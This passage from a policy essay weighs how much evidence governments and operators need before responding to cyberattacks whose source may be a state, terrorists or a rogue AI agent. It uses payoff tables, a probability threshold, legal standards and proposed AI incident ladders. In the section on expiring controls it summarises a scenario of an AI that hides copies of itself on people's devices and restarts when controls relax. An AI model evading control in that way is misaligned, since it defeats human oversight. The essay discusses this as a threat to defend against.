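In the China game, the evidence against China was weak, but its move against Taiwan seemed to quiet most doubts about who had poisoned the water. Real officials have made the mistake of suspecting a country because they were already in a dispute with it. Baliga and colleagues describe how, in 1998, the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq when it discovered intruders taking data from military computers through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

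Most of the CSIS participants said the attacker's intent didn't matter, while RAND's participants wanted to know whether the attack was an accident. Both views make sense for their scenarios, because a threat may deter a state regardless of what the state intended, but not a stray AI agent.

In *Defense through Offense*, her testimony to Congress, Harding (2026) proposes that the United States announce it will assume any cyberattack on critical infrastructure is meant to be destructive. This might reduce hesitation, but it would be a bad rule if the attacker were a stray AI agent, and the government would still need to know whom to retaliate against. She also suggests retaliating for an adversary's overall pattern of attacks instead of for each one. That seems more promising, because the government wouldn't have to be sure who was behind any single attack.

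### Other reasons to hesitate or escalate

Governments can also hesitate when they know which AI model is involved. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded its developer. The officials debated whether they faced a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold for one. Acting against the developer also meant admitting the government's own failure. These officials, too, discussed hardening critical infrastructure, which they could do without agreeing on a threshold or admitting failure.

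The RAND participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward aggressive and preventive action. A government could therefore feel pressure to act before the next attack while still being too unsure of the culprit to retaliate.

Survey experiments measure such effects more directly, although the two described here studied cadets and the public, who don't decide how a country responds. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, tested how cadets at the US Military Academy would respond to attacks that a state could deny because it had used cyber operations or a proxy group. The cadets were more likely to favor escalation after deniable attacks, but they chose less intense responses. A victim may still know who carried out a deniable attack, so deniability differs from uncertainty. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023),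 in *Responding to uncertainty*, studied uncertainty itself and found that both the certainty and the timing of attribution affect public support for retaliation.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a much larger wargame, Tantalus, which 1,090 players have played in 394 sessions. Each player chooses an action, hears the other players' threats and may then choose again, so the researchers can see when a threat changes a player's choice. Booth and Reddie concede that players may not behave like real policymakers. Still, a similar design could test the RAND finding. Researchers could ask groups to choose a response, tell half of the groups who the attacker is, let every group choose again, and count how many in each half switch.

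### A payoff table

An example with invented numbers shows what a government gains by learning who carried out an attack. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that China did it, a 20% chance that terrorists did and a 30% chance that a rogue AI did. They score four responses from 0 (very bad) to 100 (ideal).

| Response | China (50%) | Terrorists (20%) | Rogue AI (30%) | Weighted average |
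|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilize against China | 80 | 10 | 0 | 42 |
| Form a coalition against terrorists | 20 | 80 | 40 | 38 |
| Lock down networks jointly with China | 10 | 50 | 90 | 42 |
| Harden and isolate systems at home | 60 | 65 | 50 | 58 |

Mobilizing is best if China is guilty, the coalition is best against terrorists, and the joint lockdown is best against a rogue AI. Hardening is never the best response, but it never scores below 50. If officials consider 50 the lowest acceptable score, hardening is the only response acceptable in every case. It also has the highest average score, so they should choose it if they have to decide immediately.

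If they could learn the culprit first, they would always choose the best response for that culprit. Their average score would be:

(0.5 × 80) + (0.2 × 80) + (0.3 × 90) = 83

Learning the culprit is therefore worth 83 − 58 = 25 points.

Learning only whether China was responsible would give them about three-quarters of the benefit of a full identification. If it was China, they mobilize and score 80. If it wasn't, the chances become 40% for terrorists and 60% for a rogue AI, and the joint lockdown is best, with an average score of 74. Overall, they can expect an average of 77 if they will learn the answer before choosing, which is 19 points more than without it.

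However, if the officials do nothing while they investigate, and they lose four points a day to the attack, a week's delay loses them 28 points, which is more than they gain from knowing who attacked. They would do better to harden their systems immediately and change course when they learn the culprit. Even if the late start loses them ten points, they average 73, compared with 58 for hardening alone and 55 for waiting idly.

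### What the table leaves out

The scale doesn't go low enough for the worst mistakes. Mobilizing against an innocent nuclear power could start a war, which deserves a score far below 0. Changing that score to −1,000 wouldn't affect the 25 points, because the officials would still harden if they didn't know the culprit and would never mobilize against China if they knew it was innocent. But real investigators can be wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would do so much harm that even a fairly reliable answer might be worth very little. Working out how sure the officials must be before they mobilize requires a separate calculation.

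The list of suspects is also too short. A Chinese laboratory might have lost control of an agent, in which case China would be both the source of the attack and the best partner for stopping it. If the agent belonged to an American company, calling the company might work better than any of the four responses.

The probabilities in the table are also held fixed, although attackers can influence them. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are more likely to imitate a state that is aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. If the United States were known to seek China's cooperation whenever an attack looked like the work of a rogue AI, China would have a reason to make its own attacks look that way.

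Hardening may be difficult to defend in public. In the CSIS game about Russia, one participant mocked the idea of telling voters, some of them freezing or in the hospital, that the government would "patch their systems". Elected officials might choose a visible response that scores lower, particularly if people had died.

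## How much evidence each response should require

An official considering a military strike should be far surer of the facts than an administrator who wants to block an address for an hour. How sure each needs to be depends on how much harm the response would prevent and how much harm a mistake would cause.

### The threshold

Let B be the harm that a response averts if the suspicion behind it is right, C the harm it does if the suspicion is wrong, and p the probability that the suspicion is right. On average, the response does more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Solving for p gives:

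p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a mistaken response would do as much harm as a correct one would avert, the suspicion only has to be more likely right than wrong to justify responding. If a mistake would do nine times as much harm as a correct response would avert, the suspicion has to be more than 90% likely to be right.

Some responses hurt bystanders even when the suspicion is right, so B should be the harm averted minus the harm to bystanders. If a rogue agent would do $100 million of damage, and shutting down its data center for a day would cost other customers $40 million, then B is $60 million and C is $40 million. These amounts, like the others in this table, are invented.

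| Response | The claim that p refers to | B | C | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address for an hour | This address is sending attacks | $1,900 | $100 | 5% |
| Revoke a key | An intruder has this key | $45,000 | $5,000 | 10% |
| Shut down a data center for a day | The agent is running in this building | $60 million | $40 million | 40% |
| Launch a military strike on a state | This state is responsible | $5 billion | $95 billion | 95% |

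Responses further down the table require more confidence, and they also depend on claims that are harder to establish. A government might be 99% sure that a server is attacking it. If it is, the government might be 80% sure that a particular group controls the server, and if that is also true, 70% sure that a foreign state directs the group. It can block the server without hesitation. But the probability that all three claims are true is only 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 55%, far too low to justify a strike on the state. To reach 95% with equal confidence in each claim, the government would need to be more than 98% sure of each one.

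The accuracy of a test is not p either, as the earlier example with 200 possible sources showed.

B is also smaller when defenders have a decent alternative, which raises the threshold for a dangerous response. In the payoff table for a national response, mobilizing against a guilty China scored only 20 points more than hardening systems at home. If mobilizing against an innocent China scored −1,000, it would be 1,056 points worse than hardening, and officials would need to be 1,056 ÷ (1,056 + 20) ≈ 98% sure of China's guilt before mobilizing.

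### When to wait for more evidence

Passing the threshold means that acting is better than never acting. It may still be better to wait an hour and find out more.

Suppose the operator of the data center is 60% sure that the agent is in the building, and a search of the machines would settle the question. There is a 40% chance that a shutdown costing $40 million would be a mistake, so waiting for the result saves (1 − p) × C = 0.4 × $40 million = $16 million on average. But if the agent would do $5 million of damage an hour, each hour of waiting costs 0.6 × $5 million = $3 million on average. The operator should therefore wait if the search would take less than about five hours and 20 minutes, and otherwise shut down immediately.

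This assumes the search gives a definite answer. If p would stay above 40% whatever the search found, the operator would shut the building down anyway and would gain nothing by waiting. Identifying the thief before revoking a stolen key is useless for the same reason.

Punishment can usually wait. Mejia distinguishes a counterstrike that limits the damage from an immediate threat from one that punishes the attacker, and notes that only the first is defensive under international law. A government that waits six weeks to retaliate may lose some deterrent effect, but it can still stop the current attack in the meantime by blocking or disconnecting the attacking machines.

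### Short measures that expire

A short measure can start on weaker evidence because a mistake does less damage. The one-hour block in the table prevents $2,000 of damage and loses a shop $100 in sales from innocent visitors, so its threshold is 100 ÷ 2,000 = 5%. A full day's block would lose the shop $2,400 and might prevent only $5,000 of damage in total, because attackers tend to move to new addresses. That would put its threshold at 48%. An administrator who is 20% sure should block the address for an hour and look for more evidence in the meantime.

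The block should then lapse unless somebody renews it. To renew it, an administrator must check whether the address is still attacking, while a permanent block can outlast the attack by years because nobody thinks about it. A larger measure should preferably have a reviewer other than the person who ordered it, since people are reluctant to admit their own mistakes.

Letting controls expire automatically is dangerous if the attacker can wait. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on people's devices, along with a program that reads the news and restarts the AI when governments relax their controls. A published expiry date would help such an AI.

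Gruetzemacher proposes two kinds of measures. For accidents, such as several AI systems driving one another out of control, he recommends circuit breakers that are automatic and easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. For an AI that is trying to escape control, he wants officials to authorize each measure and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

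To choose between them, officials need to know something about how the attacker behaves, but not who it is. If they can't tell yet, they could start with a circuit breaker and require a decision at a fixed time on whether to lift or keep it, so that neither happens by default. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would instead keep an order in force if the Secretary of Homeland Security failed to answer a company's appeal. That default is reasonable for one company's model but would be much harder to defend for a region's internet connection.

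A response that looks reversible may not be. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, judge whether an incident is reversible by asking separately about containing it, regaining control, restoring the technical systems and restoring society. The same questions are useful for judging whether a response is reversible. An operator who shuts down a data center can switch it back on in an hour, but that doesn't undo a delay to surgery at a hospital that relied on it.

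### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

American intelligence analysts express p in words. ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies, assigns percentage ranges to seven terms in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. With the invented numbers above, a government would need a judgment of "almost certain" before a military strike.

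Analysts may also state their confidence, which describes how good the basis for their judgment is. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. In an invented example from a National Intelligence University paper, analysts can sensibly have moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. It makes no sense for them to have low confidence that the invasion is almost certain, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty.

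Whether to wait depends on how much evidence supports an estimate, as well as on the probability itself. Suppose two teams both think there is a 60% chance that an agent is in the data center. One has compared a week of logs from three systems, while the other has seen a single alert. Both have the same case for acting now because the probability is the same. But another hour of work could easily change the second team's estimate, so that team has more reason to wait.

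A confidence level can be hard to interpret. The university found that ODNI's rules didn't define the levels and that agencies disagreed about the criteria. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The security company Sophos, in its *Confidence assessment*, reserves high confidence for judgments with good reporting from several sources, few gaps and little potential for deception, and warns that even these may be wrong.

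Governments seldom tell the public how likely an attribution is to be correct or how confident they are in it. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German research organization Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that states did so in only a few instances. SC Magazine's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* quotes a speaker at a security conference who put the confidence behind White House attributions, from Sony Pictures to NotPetya, at "100 percent", which is above the 99% maximum on ODNI's scale.

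### What courts require

Courts don't use the formula, but their standards fit it fairly well. In a civil suit, wrongly making the defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly denying the plaintiff compensation, so B and C are roughly equal and the plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely than not. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that C is ten times B, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

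| Standard | What it requires | What it governs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | A reasonable basis for suspicion; courts give no percentage | American search warrants, arrests and indictments | A judge, or a grand jury for indictments |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Most civil suits, and civil forfeiture | A judge or jury |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A firm belief | Some civil cases with serious consequences | A judge or jury |
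| Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | Near-certainty, though less than scientific certainty | Criminal convictions | Usually a jury |
| Fully conclusive evidence | Judges who are fully convinced | Exceptionally grave charges against a state | The International Court of Justice |

An indictment is weaker evidence than it sounds because it requires only probable cause. Grindal and colleagues point out that grand juries meet in private and give the accused no chance to present evidence. Prosecutors may have had overwhelming evidence when the United States charged six Russian officers in 2020, but they didn't need it to get the indictment.

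Mejia thinks governments can borrow these ideas for cyberattacks, because courts have always had to decide who did something, and how serious it was, without scientific certainty. But a court usually has months to decide, hears both sides, and leaves things as they are if it isn't convinced, whereas a network administrator who does nothing may be letting a theft continue.

The law on countermeasures fits the formula less neatly. Davis writes in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution*, a paper for NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn, that a state taking countermeasures must in effect be sure beyond a reasonable doubt who was responsible, because the law doesn't excuse mistakes about that. Davis contrasts this with self-defense, which allows military force but treats mistakes less strictly. The difference seems backwards judging by C alone, but it makes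 more sense if B is also larger in self-defense, since the state may be trying to stop an attack that is killing people.

### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice applied the most demanding standard of proof for states in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). On November 19, 2026, it found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. The Court had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide.

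The International Court of Justice (ICJ) requires fully conclusive evidence for a charge of genocide. If the evidence of intent is circumstantial, intent to destroy the group must also be the only reasonable inference. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued before the ruling that these tests make findings of genocide rare by design.

Even a very strict standard leaves a lot to judgment. All the judges accepted the tests but disagreed about the result. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026) reports that the majority was "fully convinced" of the intent, although it found that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of the four kinds of genocidal act it alleged. The six dissenters thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were also reasonable explanations. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, explains that another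 aim doesn't rule out genocide, because a government can intend both. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic concludes that the Court kept its strict wording but was more flexible about the evidence than in earlier cases.

Genocide is a far graver charge than almost any cyberattack, so the Court's test for intent may not apply to cyberattacks. If judges did apply it to an intrusion, logs consistent with both a state operation and a rogue AI agent would not be enough to convict the state. The ruling came nine years after the killings, and a government can't wait that long for proof before defending itself. The standard is useful mainly as a warning to governments that they may one day have to prove a grave accusation against a state.

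### Proposed ladders for AI incidents

Developers' safety frameworks offer little help. RAND found that they differ on how to escalate a risk. Several 2026 proposals try to address this by matching responses to the seriousness of an AI incident.

Gruetzemacher's ladder has three classes. The lowest covers measures that affect at most a single data center, such as closer monitoring or isolating one system. The middle class includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. The highest includes shutting off power across whole regions. Because that could affect billions of people, he reserves this class for an imminent loss of human control and requires "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level. He concedes that officials may not be able to get such verification quickly. He also leaves detection and verification mostly outside his framework,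 so it specifies who should authorize each class of measures more clearly than how sure they must be.

Gomez and colleagues are more specific about the first step, which is to tell other governments. They developed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs international coordination. When they applied the criteria to ten incidents, five qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert and three for neither.

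Three events trigger escalation even if nobody has confirmed harm: an AI helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, someone takes a model's weights without authorization, or a developer loses control of a model. Gomez and colleagues think such early triggers are justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organization can see both the danger and its results. They based these triggers on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

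Critics of California's AI safety law, SB 53, object that it counts a theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then, the thief may have made copies that nobody can recover. A mistaken report to another government would do very little harm, which is another reason to report early. This reasoning would not support an automatic shutdown on the same evidence.

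*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, ranks warning signs on five levels, from 0 for normal operation to 4 for widespread incidents, deliberate concealment or measurable harm. Signs that appear only in research or controlled tests count as level 1. OpenAI's June alert would presumably have been level 1, and it came less than two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion began. A laboratory should therefore not leave a test running just because the warning sign is only level 1, particularly since pausing one causes so little disruption.

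### Objections to graduated thresholds

Even if nobody can estimate B and C precisely in a crisis, a rough guess is often enough. If the one-hour block cost the shop four times as much as expected, its threshold would rise from 5% to 20%, and an administrator who can see the attack in the logs would still be sure enough. A strike needs very strong evidence under any plausible estimate. The estimate matters most for the data center, where doubling the customers' losses would raise the threshold from 40% to 80%.

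Operators should therefore estimate how much harm such a shutdown would do before they need one. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* similarly recommends that officials decide in advance what harms they find acceptable. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for disproving a severe alert is a simple example of a rule set in advance. Someone other than the person deciding should also estimate C, because bystanders may bear most of it.

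A claim that a rogue AI might end civilization creates a more serious problem, because a large enough B makes the formula seem to justify almost anything on a tiny suspicion, even nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere. But B is only the harm that the response would avert, which is much less if the response probably won't work and may be nothing on balance if it might start a nuclear war. Officials should also compare the response with milder measures against the same danger. These corrections remove the most absurd results, but they don't make the remaining numbers reliable, which is a good reason to require several people to approve any irreversible step.

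Attackers can also plant evidence to make defenders harm themselves. Suppose a government disconnects any hospital whose network shows traces of a rogue agent. Ten hospitals show these traces, and six of them really have a rogue agent. If attackers learn of the rule and plant the same traces at 20 more hospitals, only six of the 30 alarms are real, so p drops from 60% to 20% even though the traces look the same.

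Kevin Mandia, a security executive, said at a conference covered by SC Magazine that states may avoid false flags because they don't want everyone using them. Olympic Destroyer shows that states don't always hold back, and criminals have even less reason to. Defenders can limit what any automatic rule may do, so that a forged trace causes at most an hour's inconvenience. Before taking a larger step, they should look for evidence that the attacker couldn't have written, such as a hosting company's billing records.

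Several reports can look like strong confirmation when they all repeat one source. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a certain company's agent is responsible, and they receive a report that is five times as likely if the agent is responsible as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or about 36%. Three such reports, if independent, would raise the odds to 125:9, or about 93%. But if all three rely on the same log file, the probability is still about 36%. Officials who treated them as independent would be sure enough to shut down the data center when they should still be investigating. They can avoid this by tracing every report to its original evidence before counting it separately.

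Finally, small measures can add up to a large one. An administrator could renew a one-hour block 720 times in a month, each time considering only the next hour. The shop would lose $72,000 in sales, and the harm to a blocked household might grow even faster, since an hour without access to its bank is a nuisance but a month could mean missed rent. Gomez and colleagues see the same problem with incidents and recommend assessing those with a common cause together. Defenders should also assess their own repeated measures together. Once the renewals add up to a day, they should require as much evidence as a day-long block would have at the start.
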